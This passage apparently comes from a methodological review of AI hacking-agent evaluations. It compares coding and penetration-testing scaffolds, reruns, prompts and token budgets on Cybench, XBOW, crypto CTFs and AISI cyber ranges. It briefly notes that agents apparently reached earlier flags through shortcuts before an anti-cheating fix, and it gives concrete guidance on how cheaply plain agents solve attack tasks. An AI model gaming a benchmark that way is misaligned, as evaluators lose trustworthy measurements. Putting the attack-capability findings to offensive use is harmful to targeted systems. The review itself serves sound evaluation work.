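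The four scaffolds mostly solved the same tasks, though. If each had solved the same number of tasks but at random from the 33, together they would have solved about 28 on average. They actually solved 17, close to the minimum possible of 15, and Claude Code and Codex had the same result on 31 of the 33 tasks. The 16 tasks that none of the four solved probably need a better model, or at least more than a different agent loop around the same model.

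### How much would reruns add?

The three exclusive solves could also be due to chance, because a second run of the same agent might also add new solves. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat runs within a scaffold and that reruns might recover some of the exclusive solves.

Other studies suggest how many tasks a rerun might add. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on programming tasks, and also reran the same agents unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the scaffold changed 13% of outcomes at the median, the same as rerunning the agent unchanged. Swapping the model changed 26%. When Dhakal and colleagues reran their XBOW agent, 21% of outcomes changed. On 33 tasks, these rerun rates would mean four to seven changes. If half of those were new successes, a single rerun of Codex would add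 two to four tasks to its 15, compared with the two added by the other three scaffolds.

Liu and Han also checked whether exclusive solves repeat. With two Qwen models, they looked at tasks that only one scaffold in a pair solved in each of two rounds. The same scaffold solved the task both times in five cases, and the successful scaffold changed in seven, about what chance would produce. In the same test on two models in one scaffold, the same model solved the task both times in 10 of 15 cases. These are coding tasks, and hacking scaffolds may differ more than coding agents do. Still, nobody has shown that the three exclusive solves on Cybench would repeat.

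Some evidence also comes from hacking tasks. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* reports three runs of a single executor with GPT-5 on 30 of the XBOW applications. The executor solved an average of 15 tasks per run and 19 different tasks across the three runs, so retrying the same agent twice added four tasks. Alias Robotics had also tested alias2-mini on the same 33 Cybench tasks, with three attempts at each. It solved 16, one fewer than the four scaffolds combined, but under different time and cost limits.

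Even a large comparison of scaffolds can't separate their effects from chance unless it includes reruns. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five coding scaffolds, all with GPT-4o, on 300 software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, and at least one of the five solved 184. *ReCreate* treats the 37 extra issues, or 12 percentage points, as successes that a better scaffold could reach with the same model. But in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that one unchanged coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks with one attempt at each and 52.9% with five. The model and issues were different, but retries alone produced a larger gain than the one *ReCreate* attributes to scaffolds.

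To separate the two effects, an evaluator could run one scaffold four times and compare the union of its results with the union of results from four different scaffolds. Four Codex runs would have cost about $6,900, less than the $8,841 total for the four scaffolds.

### The blackboard and its control

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also let the four agents work together on the same task at the same time. The agents could post partial results for one another on a shared "blackboard", a text file that all four could open. The run ended when one of them found the flag.

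Software between the agents and the model added instructions to read the file and post findings, on the first turn and after every eight requests. It stopped adding them halfway through the time limit so that the agents could work undisturbed. The instructions varied by agent. Codex was the main writer, GCAI mostly read, Claude Code got only the opening instruction, and CAI got none because it had never followed them. Over the 33 tasks, the agents made 77 posts, 43 of them by Codex.

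The control was a "parallel race", in which the same four agents worked on separate copies of the target without seeing one another's notes. This is a good control because both teams have the same mix of scaffolds and the same advantage from working in parallel.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 15 | 18.4 | $1,713 |
| Claude Code alone | 15 | 26.8 | $5,122 |
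| Four scaffolds, one after another | 17 | 91.5 | $8,841 |
| Parallel race | 17 | 24.0 | $7,322 |
| Blackboard | 19 | 20.2 | $5,480 |

The blackboard solved 19 tasks and the race solved 17, with one run of each. Even if the blackboard solved every task the race did plus two more, the p-value would be 0.50. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues name five tasks that only the blackboard solved and one that only the race solved, which would give the blackboard 21 tasks instead of the reported 19. If the race was alone in solving three tasks, which would match the totals, the p-value would be 0.73.

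CAI solved three of the five tasks, each in under five minutes, without reading the blackboard or writing to it, so shared findings cannot explain those successes. CAI had failed on the same three tasks when it ran alone, so the successes look like ordinary variation between runs, which a rerun of the race would also have produced. Sharing may have helped with only the other two tasks, one solved by Codex and one by Claude Code.

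The race itself shows some of this variation. It solved one task that none of the separate runs had solved and missed one that at least one of them had solved, though the agents were unchanged. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues are more cautious near the end of the paper than in its summary. They write that in early trials of other ways to coordinate the agents, a team built on one model coordinated mostly in name only, and that claims about coverage cannot yet rely on such coordination.

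The blackboard reportedly did 27% better than Claude Code at a similar cost. Codex is a stricter comparison because it matched Claude Code's score at a third of the cost. Three full runs of Codex would have cost $5,139, slightly less than the blackboard, and might well have solved as many tasks.

### Unequal limits and earlier results

The five scaffolds ran under different limits. CAI's settings limited it to 100 turns and $10 per run, while the others had no cost cap. GCAI could take 300 turns and, if it had not found the flag, start again until time ran out. GCAI's score therefore includes retries that the other scores may not, and CAI's low score may partly reflect its caps. It is unclear how strictly those caps were applied. CAI averaged $22 per task and took 152 turns on the reverse-engineering task mentioned above, so the caps cannot have covered everything it did on a task.

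GCAI had a further advantage because its developers had tuned it on Cybench tasks, yet it solved five fewer than the two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. This is one of the more informative results in the study, because the tuning biased the comparison in GCAI's favour. Specialising a small loop for the benchmark did not make up for whatever the other two agents do better with this model.

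Alias Robotics develops the model, alias2-mini, and also develops CAI, according to *CAI* (2025). CAI came last, which does not flatter the company, but the company also develops the system that combines the scaffolds, and the paper's main conclusion is that combining them works best. The choice of model could also matter. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes an earlier model, alias1, as specialised for security work and as the model that powers CAI. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), alias1 solved 31% of 35 Cybench tasks inside CAI. With alias2-mini, CAI solved 21% of 33. The newer model may be smaller, or the company may have made the test stricter.

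One of the paper's appendices still contains totals that seem to come from an earlier round of runs: 18 solved tasks for Claude Code, 20 for Codex, 17 for GCAI and 19 for CAI, with 29 solved by at least one agent. The final results are labelled as coming from after a fix to the anti-cheating measures, which suggests a stricter test. If the fix explains the change in totals, agents had found many of the earlier flags through shortcuts, and CAI, which fell from 19 to 7, had relied on shortcuts the most. Different settings could also have contributed.

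Some of the paper's advice still depends on the earlier totals. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend adding the scaffold that differs most from those already in a team, even if it scores badly. Their example is GCAI, which they say the best team of three needs. In the final results, however, GCAI adds nothing to the union.

### Five control flows on cryptography tasks

Comparisons are easier to interpret when the agents differ in fewer ways. For a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Do Agent Architectures Matter for Crypto CTFs?*, Voet (2026) wrote five agents that differ only in control flow, the rules for when the model plans, acts and tries again. All five used GPT-5.2 with the same shell, mathematics software and tool for submitting flags. Each agent had one attempt at each of 74 cryptography tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes and 30 turns per attempt. The tasks were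 static, so the agent received files and did not have to attack a running server.

| Control flow | What the agent does after reading the files | Tasks solved (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought | Reasons once and runs one script, with no second try | 22 |
| ReAct | Alternates thoughts, actions and results | 26 |
| ReWOO | Plans all its tool calls before seeing any results | 23 |
| ADaPT | Splits the task into smaller ones when it looks too hard or a direct attempt fails | 25 |
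| LATS | Drafts three plans, ranks them and carries out the best | 23 |

The plain ReAct agent scored highest, but it solved only four more tasks than the Chain-of-Thought agent, which could run a single script. Even if ReAct solved every task that Chain-of-Thought did, the p-value for the difference would be 0.13. The low-scoring Chain-of-Thought agent is also less minimal than its name suggests, because all five agents begin with a short loop in which they explore the files.

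About 64% of the Chain-of-Thought failures involved programming errors, such as a wrong data type or a call to a function that does not exist. Voet infers that loops help the model debug its code but do not give it new cryptographic ideas. The debugging claim is plausible, since ReAct receives the error message and can fix the script. But if most of the crashed scripts had contained the right attack, ReAct should have solved many more than four of the tasks that Chain-of-Thought failed. Many of the scripts probably also used the wrong attack, or needed more than 30 turns to fix.

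Planning hurt performance when it used up the available time. LATS ran out of time on 14 tasks (18.9%), compared with 6.8% of tasks for ReAct and 2.7% for ADaPT, and took about 2.3 times as long as Chain-of-Thought on average. LATS solved only three fewer tasks than ReAct, so a longer limit could have changed their order. Voet also restricted LATS to three plans to keep its cost comparable with the other agents'. A full version would explore and abandon many branches, so the result is not a fair test of tree search.

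ReWOO writes its plan in advance, so it cannot use the result of one calculation to choose the next, as cryptography tasks often require. ADaPT nearly matched ReAct but used 93% more tokens than Chain-of-Thought on the tasks that each solved, and 132% more over all tasks. It used some of these tokens to ask repeatedly whether a simple task needed splitting. On one lattice task, Chain-of-Thought succeeded in 145 seconds, while LATS and ADaPT reached their limits.

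ReAct did best on tasks about RSA, a widely used encryption method, solving two-thirds of them. ADaPT was the only agent to solve a discrete-logarithm task, and ReWOO was the only one to solve a task on hash functions or stream ciphers. The ADaPT and ReWOO results are each a single success in a single run. Voet does not treat them as a pattern and recommends repeated runs.

### Consistency and the choice of model

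Extra agents may make success more reliable without making new tasks solvable. For the XBOW experiment with GPT-5 described above, *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* also reports results for the executor with an evaluator that can block its actions, and for the executor with both an evaluator and a planner. Each version solved 19 of the 30 tasks at least once. The executor alone succeeded in 45 of its 90 runs, the version with an evaluator in 50, and the version with both in 53. The number of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12 for the executor alone to 14 with the evaluator and 16 with both.

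Adding both parts also cut the average cost from $0.90 to $0.59 per run, because the executor got sidetracked less and abandoned failed plans sooner. But the average run took almost three times as long, 926 seconds instead of 337. The rise in consistency covers only a few tasks and could partly be due to chance. It would not show up in a count of tasks solved at least once.

Other comparisons favor a single agent over several. Udeshi and colleagues relied on older scores for the single agent EnIGMA, but *CTFusion* (2026) reports new runs of both EnIGMA and D-CIPHER with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in live competitions and on NYU CTF Bench. EnIGMA did better in the live competitions with all three models, and it also did better on the benchmark. The live scores averaged only 5% to 7% even with three attempts, so EnIGMA's lead there may come from a handful of tasks.

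All of this evidence covers few models, and outside security the scaffold that looks better often varies by model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares ReAct with two planning designs on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points on the harder questions. The strongest Claude model gained the most from added structure on those questions, while the multi-agent design had no such advantage over ReAct with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Claude result contradicts the researchers' prediction, made before the experiment, that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. It is evidence against any simple rule that scaffolds stop mattering as models improve.

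Liu and Han traced one such reversal to a probable cause. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on 445 programming tasks. The model's replies sometimes hit a length limit, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt it to continue. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Small details such as how a scaffold handles a reply-length limit could likewise change a ranking of five scaffolds with alias2-mini if another model were used.

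## Plain coding agents set against published penetration-testing systems

Teams that publish penetration-testing systems usually compare them with older systems or a bare shell, and seldom with a coding agent that anyone can download. In *Baselines Before Architecture* (July 2026), Dhakal and colleagues ran three such agents on the 104 web applications of the XBOW set and compared the best agent's score with the published scores of two specialised systems, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2.

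### Three coding agents with GPT-5

Every application held a fresh flag, so an agent could not score by recalling one from its training data. Each agent worked in an isolated workspace that blocked access to the host machine and the software running the containers. Attempts with GPT-5 ended once they had used $0.75 worth of tokens. Each agent went through the whole set twice.

| Agent | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Cost per pass |
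|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

On the first pass, Codex solved 13 more tasks than OpenCode (McNemar p = 0.015) and 12 more than Pi (p = 0.023). If the tests were exact, these p-values imply that Codex solved 19 tasks that OpenCode missed and missed 6 that OpenCode solved, and that the split with Pi was 18 to 6. Codex and OpenCode therefore had different results on 25 tasks, only slightly more than the 22 on which Codex's own two passes differed. But each Codex pass solved 11 of those 22, whereas Codex solved most of the 25 tasks on which it and OpenCode differed.

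Pi's results are a reason to be cautious about p-values of this size. Its first pass solved 19 tasks that the second missed, and the second solved 7 that the first missed. The same test gives p = 0.03 for that difference, although the agent had not changed. The difference may be due to chance, or something outside the agent, such as the model provider's service, may have changed between the passes. The evidence for Codex is stronger when both passes are taken together, since it led by 16 and 24 tasks in the second.

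Codex also kept trying for longer. Its failed attempts cost $0.51 on average, compared with $0.17 for OpenCode and Pi. Those two mostly stopped on their own, far below the $0.75 cap, so their scores partly reflect their stopping rules. Dhakal and colleagues credit Codex with turning its extra exploration into many more solved tasks, which is true per attempt, but the advantage nearly disappears per dollar. Two passes of OpenCode cost $23.86 and solved 67 different tasks, while one pass of Codex cost $27.71 and solved 70.

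OpenAI makes both Codex and GPT-5, which may have helped Codex. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend repeating the test with models from other companies. So far, the evidence that Codex is the strongest of these three agents comes only from tests with OpenAI's models.

### Two security prompts

Specialised systems usually come with long instructions for finding weaknesses. To test whether such instructions help by themselves, Dhakal and colleagues kept Codex and GPT-5 and changed only the prompt. One version used a detailed task prompt about security testing, and the other changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before any task.

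| Prompt | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's default | 70 | 70 | 81 | $27.71 |
| Detailed task prompt | 64 | 58 | 68 | $32.81 |
| Whole-system prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 | $32.28 |

Both prompts lowered the score and raised the cost by about a sixth. With the whole-system prompt, Codex also made 30% more tool calls but didn't solve more tasks.

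None of the four passes with a security prompt reached 70, so these two prompts almost certainly gave no useful help. It is less clear whether they hurt performance. The detailed prompt did worse in both passes, but the whole-system prompt came within two tasks of the default in its second pass, and Codex varies enough between runs to produce a gap that small. OpenAI presumably tuned the default prompt for its own agent and model, so replacing it may lose some of the benefit of that tuning.

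Two prompts are a small sample, and a team that spent weeks reading failed runs might write a better prompt. Security information can also help a model that lacks it. When Deng and colleagues gave the original PentestGPT the tool documentation it was missing, GPT-4o's score on the same set rose by 11 points. GPT-5 may already know most of what the two prompts contained.

### The architecture residual

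Dhakal and colleagues define the architecture residual as the published score of a specialised system minus the score of a plain agent with the closest matching model:

residual = P − C.

P is the published share of tasks solved. C is the plain agent's average share solved over single passes, so the agent gains no advantage from repeated attempts.

| System | Model | Published score | Codex average | Residual |
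|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | +9.6 points |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | +5.2 points |

The residuals amount to ten tasks for MAPTA and about five for PentestGPT V2. On Dhakal and colleagues' scale, a residual of zero or below means the plain agent does at least as well, and one of up to 5 points means the two are practically comparable. From 5 to 15 points, the architecture may help, and above 15 it gives a substantial advantage. Both systems fall in the 5-to-15 band, though PentestGPT V2 is barely above 5.

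The residual is a simple subtraction, so it depends as much on the baseline as on the specialised system. The other GPT-5 runs in the same study give very different values for MAPTA:

| Baseline with GPT-5 | Average score | MAPTA's residual |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, default prompt | 67.3% | +9.6 |
| Codex, whole-system prompt | 61.5% | +15.4 |
| Codex, detailed task prompt | 58.7% | +18.2 |
| OpenCode | 53.4% | +23.5 |
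| Pi | 50.0% | +26.9 |

MAPTA has a "substantial" advantage over every baseline except Codex with its default prompt. A team that chose OpenCode as its baseline in good faith would have reported an advantage more than twice as large as the one over Codex.

Choosing the strongest plain agent is reasonable when the question is whether a specialised system beats what people already have. It introduces a small bias, because the best of five configurations on one set of tasks was probably a little lucky, and that luck makes the residual too small. Codex scored 70 again in the second pass, so the bias is probably minor here.

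The table also shows that the choice of scaffold can matter even when the residual is small. Codex and Pi ran the same model and ended up 17 points apart. A small residual means that a good general-purpose scaffold does nearly as well as a specialised one, but a poor scaffold of either kind can still leave much of the model's ability unused.

The plain agents look stronger still against the older specialised systems that Deng and colleagues tested. With GPT-5, the best of those systems reached 49%, counting the best of three trials, while Pi, the weakest plain agent, averaged 50%. With GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, the best reached 61%, compared with Codex's 79.8%. The two teams used different settings, and possibly different copies of the applications, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a 19-point gap. PentestGPT V2 scored 31 points higher than its own raw-shell baseline,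 but only five points higher than Codex.

### MAPTA ran as a single agent

In *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, David and Gervais (2025) report running only MAPTA's coordinator on the XBOW set, without the agents it normally directs. The coordinator executed shell commands and Python itself, and finding the flag replaced validation. They considered a single agent appropriate because the applications are fairly simple and the agent does not have to read source code.

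The run that scored 76.9% was therefore close to a minimal agent, with one model conversation, two ways to run code and a stopping rule. MAPTA's residual cannot measure the value of dividing work among agents, because this run did not divide the work. David and Gervais nevertheless conclude from the XBOW score, among other results, that multi-agent architectures can compete with commercial systems. Their tests on ten open-source applications used all the agents and found 19 vulnerabilities, but had no single-agent comparison.

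Something else must explain the ten extra tasks, possibly reasoning effort. David and Gervais used GPT-5 at a high setting, and Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that effort and budget were unequal. MAPTA also received each challenge's description, some of which hinted at the weakness. If the plain agents did not see the same text, those tasks were easier for MAPTA.

Chance could also explain the lead of ten. If MAPTA's run and one Codex pass disagreed on 22 tasks, as Codex's own passes did, the split would be 16 to 6, with a p-value of 0.05. With 26 disagreements, the p-value would be 0.08. A proper test is possible because Dhakal and colleagues released a table of all 1,456 attempts in their study, and MAPTA's result on each challenge is also public.

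The lead is also uneven across types of weakness. On the 13 tasks about server-side template injection, where an attacker inserts code into the templates a server uses to build its pages, MAPTA solved 11 and Codex averaged 6.5. On the 23 tasks about cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, MAPTA solved 13 and Codex averaged 16.5. A generally better design should not solve three or four fewer tasks in the largest of these categories. A difference in prompts, hints or luck could easily help in one category and hurt in another.

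### Which PentestGPT V2 score to use

The residual for PentestGPT V2 depends on whether the 85% is a best score or a mean. Deng and colleagues describe it in their results text as the best of three trials, with a mean of 83%, but the caption of their results table describes every figure as a mean. Comparing the 83% mean with Codex's 79.8%, the mean of two passes, reduces the residual to 3.2 points. That brings PentestGPT V2 into the range that Dhakal and colleagues call practically comparable.

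The models are also only approximately matched. PentestGPT V2's 85% score used GPT-5.2's extended reasoning mode. In the standard mode, it scored 76%, below Codex's average. This nine-point difference is larger than PentestGPT V2's remaining lead over Codex, so even a modest mismatch in reasoning effort between the two studies could remove the lead or double it.

The residuals of 9.6 and 5.2 come from different systems running different models, and neither team published a run with the other's model. The drop is therefore not enough to show that scaffolds matter less as models improve, a trend Deng and colleagues argue for among older systems. We don't know how much of its lead, if any, MAPTA would have kept with GPT-5.2.

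### Two passes set against one

Across two passes with GPT-5, Codex solved 81 different tasks, or 77.9% of the set, one task more than MAPTA. Across two passes with GPT-5.2, it solved 92 different tasks, or 88.5%, compared with 85.0% for PentestGPT V2. Dhakal and colleagues conclude that repeated runs of a plain agent can match or beat the published scores of some architectures.

The comparison gives Codex two attempts at each task and MAPTA one. If MAPTA also gained 11 tasks from a second run, it would reach 91 and again lead by ten. The two Codex runs cost $55.42, compared with $21.38 for the published MAPTA run. Dhakal and colleagues do not use the union of the two Codex runs to compute the residual, and they caution that it is not the same as a single published run.

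The union shows that someone with $55 to spend and a way to recognise success could have solved as many of these tasks with an unmodified coding agent as MAPTA solved in its published run. This helps in estimating what an unskilled attacker could do. It does not show whether MAPTA's specialised design is better, because MAPTA would benefit from retries too.

Similar counts don't mean that the agents solve the same tasks. Codex solved 81 and MAPTA solved 80, but Codex may have missed some of the tasks that MAPTA solved. Comparing the two sets would show whether MAPTA can solve any task that a second Codex attempt cannot.

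### Newer models in the same agent

Dhakal and colleagues then kept Codex and its default prompt and changed the model.

| Model | Average score | Solved at least once | First pass | Second pass | Cost per pass | Cap per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 81 | 70 | 70 | $27.71 | $0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 92 | 84 | 82 | $50.49 | $1.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 99 | 96 | 96 | $69.53 | $5.00 |

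Each new model added 12.5 points, more than either residual. GPT-5.5 was also more consistent than GPT-5, with six tasks changing between passes rather than 22.

Newer models also had higher spending caps, so part of the gain could come from extra spending. To check, Dhakal and colleagues discarded every GPT-5.5 success that had cost more than a given limit. GPT-5.5 still solved 89 tasks for no more than $0.75 each and 93 for no more than $1.50. If those counts describe a single pass, its lead over GPT-5 at the same cap is 19 tasks instead of 26, so most of the improvement remains.

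A dollar cap puts the newer model, GPT-5.5, at a disadvantage because its tokens cost more. It used 103 million tokens over two passes, compared with 184 million for GPT-5 and 289 million for GPT-5.2, but still cost the most. Its advantage would probably be larger if the cap were on tokens instead of dollars.

The figures for GPT-5.2 are less exact because the runner used a placeholder price to decide when to stop those attempts, so the real cap was not precisely $1.50. Dhakal and colleagues later recalculated the costs from official prices. They also tested the models one after another instead of in random order, so any change in the service or software between tests would look like a difference between the models.

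With GPT-5.5, plain Codex slightly exceeded PentestGPT V2's best published score, which was 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. The margin is about one task and the models differ, so Dhakal and colleagues present this as evidence about model progress rather than scaffolds. Still, a reader in 2026 who saw only the headline scores might credit PentestGPT V2's design with a result that a newer model reaches without it.

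Published comparisons sometimes vary the model and the scaffold together. *AWE* (2026) describes a web-testing system that solved 51.9% of the XBOW set with Claude Sonnet 4, and compares this with MAPTA's 76.9% with GPT-5. The 25-point gap could come from the model, the scaffold or both. AWE's score looks respectable for its model, since the five systems that Deng and colleagues ran with Claude Sonnet 4 solved between 37% and 46%. Computing a residual would require a score for a plain coding agent with Sonnet 4.

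Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 already scores 92.3% on this benchmark, so even a perfect specialised system using the same model would score only 7.7 points higher, a residual too small to be labelled "substantial".

### Repaired and public tasks

Dhakal and colleagues repaired about 40 of the ageing XBOW applications, and David and Gervais repaired 43. Each team made its own fixes, and a fix can make a weakness easier or harder to find. If differences between the repaired copies changed the outcome of five tasks, the effect would be as large as PentestGPT V2's entire residual.

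0sec (2026), the developer of another hacking tool, reports that 39 of the 104 applications would not build from the original files and that its tool solved 45 of the other 65. This is 69% of the tasks that worked, but 43% of the full set. On a repaired copy, it reports solving 91 of 104, though that total pools successes from 74 runs with varying settings. The same tool can therefore have a headline score of 43%, 69% or 88%, depending on repairs and retries.

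The tasks have also been public since 2024, so a model may have learned from its training data where an application's weakness lies, even though the flags are fresh. As of August 2025, David and Gervais had found no published solutions online, but they then released their own code and results, which may be in later models' training data. This is a bigger problem for comparing models than for the residual, which compares two agents using roughly the same model, so both would benefit from anything it had memorized.

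An agent with internet access could also look up an application's source code during a run. The isolated workspace kept agents away from the host machine, but Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that the data they released is not enough to confirm every network address the agents tried to reach. They suggest testing on private applications, or on public ones altered so that they behave the same but look different.

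### Cost and the case for specialised scaffolds

Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that specialised scaffolds can be useful. They point out that MAPTA cost less than Codex, at $0.206 per task compared with $0.266, and credit better planning with reducing wasted exploration. The difference is larger per solved task, at about $0.27 for MAPTA and $0.40 for Codex.

MAPTA's saving looks real, but the published counts don't fit the explanation that it explored less. It executed an average of 25 commands per task, while Codex made about 24 tool calls. MAPTA used about 55 million tokens for the full set and a Codex pass used about 92 million, so MAPTA probably saved money by sending less text with each call. A small scaffold with short prompts also does this, without any planning.

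These dollar figures also depend on the provider's discount for repeated text. About 94% of MAPTA's input tokens cost one-tenth of the normal rate. Without the discount, the run would have cost about $78 instead of $21.

The cost comparison with PentestGPT V2 is less exact because its $0.18 per task is a median, while Codex's $0.486 with GPT-5.2 is a mean. A few long failures raise a mean much more than a median. MAPTA's mean, for example, is 1.8 times its median of $0.117. If the same ratio held for PentestGPT V2, its mean would be about $0.32, still a third below Codex's. Codex was faster, however, with a median of 106 seconds per task against PentestGPT V2's 3.2 minutes.

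A scaffold could save more money by stopping failing attempts sooner. Codex with GPT-5 spent about 62% of its money on tasks it failed. MAPTA's failures had a median cost of $0.357, compared with $0.073 for its successes. David and Gervais suggest stopping an attempt after about 40 tool calls, $0.30 or 300 seconds, since few of MAPTA's successes needed more than 40 calls. They caution that hard tasks cause both the high costs and the failures, so spending more does not itself make an agent fail. Such a rule would reduce spending but would not solve any more tasks, and it would lose the occasional slow success.

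Dhakal and colleagues also list abilities that a specialised scaffold might add: keeping track of passwords and sessions over a long attack, abandoning weak lines of attack, demanding proof that an exploit worked, and controlling a browser. They tested none of these, and the XBOW set is poorly suited to testing the first two because most of its tasks take one to three steps. Deng and colleagues designed PentestGPT V2's planning and memory for longer attacks, so a remaining gap of a few points on short web tasks is weak evidence against their claim that planning helps on a network of several machines.

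XBOW, the company that created the benchmark, makes a stronger claim for specialised software. In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, Ziegler (2025) reports that GPT-5 performed as expected by itself but doubled the performance of XBOW's agent when run in the company's platform. The doubling seems to come from comparing the platform before and after a change of model, which would make it an effect of the model, like the one Dhakal and colleagues measured in Codex. Showing what the platform adds would require running a plain agent with GPT-5 on the same targets.

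David and Gervais cite XBOW's claim of 84.6% on the benchmark in July 2024. That was a year before GPT-5 was released, and the score is 17 points higher than Codex later achieved with GPT-5. If XBOW's score came from single attempts with a 2024 model, its scaffold contributed a great deal. But the company wrote the tasks itself and hasn't published its method in enough detail to check the result.

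Neither the MAPTA team nor the PentestGPT V2 team seems to have replied publicly to Dhakal and colleagues. PentestGPT has meanwhile come to rely on plain agents itself. By August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT*, its software was directing Claude Code or Codex through reconnaissance, exploitation and a written walkthrough. Researchers could now run Codex alone and then inside PentestGPT, with the same model, budget and repaired applications. This would test what PentestGPT adds far more cleanly than subtracting scores from different papers.

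## Experiments that give a simple agent more tokens and attempts

A test of Codex alone against Codex inside PentestGPT would need to give both the same token budget, because planners, validators and extra agents all use tokens that a plain loop could use for more turns or another attempt. If a larger system solves more tasks but uses four times as many tokens, either its design or the extra tokens could explain the lead. An evaluator can separate the two by giving the plain loop as many tokens.

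### Two invented comparisons

Suppose a planner system and a plain loop use the same model on 100 tasks. The table shows how many tasks each solves at three budgets, with two possible sets of results for the loop.

| Tokens per task | Planner system | Plain loop, case A | Plain loop, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 33 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 million | 43 | 46 | 42 |
| 8 million | 50 | 51 | 43 |

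Comparing the planner system at 8 million tokens with the loop at 2 million would show the planner system ahead by ten tasks in both cases. In case A, that lead disappears when the loop also gets 8 million tokens. When both get 2 million, the loop is ahead because planning uses up much of the small budget. In case B, the loop gains little from extra tokens, and the planner system still leads by seven tasks when the token budgets are equal.

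Before crediting the planner in case B, the evaluator should also split the loop's 8 million tokens across four separate attempts. If those attempts together solve 44 different tasks, the planner system still solves six more, a difference that could be due to chance but not to its token use.

Agents with the same limit may use different amounts of it. In the XBOW tests with GPT-5, OpenCode and Pi usually gave up long before they reached their limit. A loop that restarts an agent after it gives up takes only a few lines of code, so a planner should have to outperform such a loop, even though deciding when to continue is arguably part of what a good scaffold contributes.

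None of the comparisons described so far plots curves for both a planner system and a plain loop. Several studies plot them for plain loops, which gives an idea of how large a lead extra tokens and attempts can produce by themselves.

### More tokens on The Last Ones

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a corporate network. The agent, a standard ReAct loop with hacking tools, had to steal data from a protected internal database. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%.

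That figure is probably a relative gain for Opus 4.6. Adding 59% to 9.8 steps gives 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports for Opus 4.6 with 100 million tokens. If so, ten times as many tokens added about six steps, while 18 months of model progress added about eight at a fixed budget. As Folkerts and colleagues point out, using the larger budget takes no particular technical skill from the operator, whereas building a good planner does.

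The number of steps completed grew roughly with the logarithm of the token count, so each doubling added a similar number of steps, about 1.7 for Opus 4.6. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would need some 67 billion tokens to complete all 32 steps. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, especially since the steps differ in difficulty, but it suggests that more tokens alone would not have enabled this model to complete them all.

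Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A difference as large as 3 versus 6 successes would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

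AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. On Zero Energy, a later and better-defended range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The curves are less precise at high token counts because AISI ran three of the models, including Claude Opus 4.5, 15 times up to 10 million tokens but only five times up to 100 million. It tested GPT-4o only up to 10 million. AISI also used only one scaffold for the range results, so they show how far a simple agent can get, but a planner might have got further or used fewer tokens.

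### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's data from The Last Ones and 71 CTF tasks to look for the point where more tokens stop helping. Ten models each attempted every CTF task five times, with compaction and up to 50 million tokens per run.

To decide whether a curve had flattened, they measured its slope at the end of the budget:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2.

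The slope is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a curve counts as flat if its slope is below 1. On the CTF tasks, none of the ten models' curves had flattened by 50 million tokens. But a curve can easily count as rising under this test. Each model has 355 runs (five on each of 71 tasks), and two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to push the slope above 1.

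*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, March 2026), which describes tests with the AI security company Irregular, gives stronger evidence that late successes matter. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

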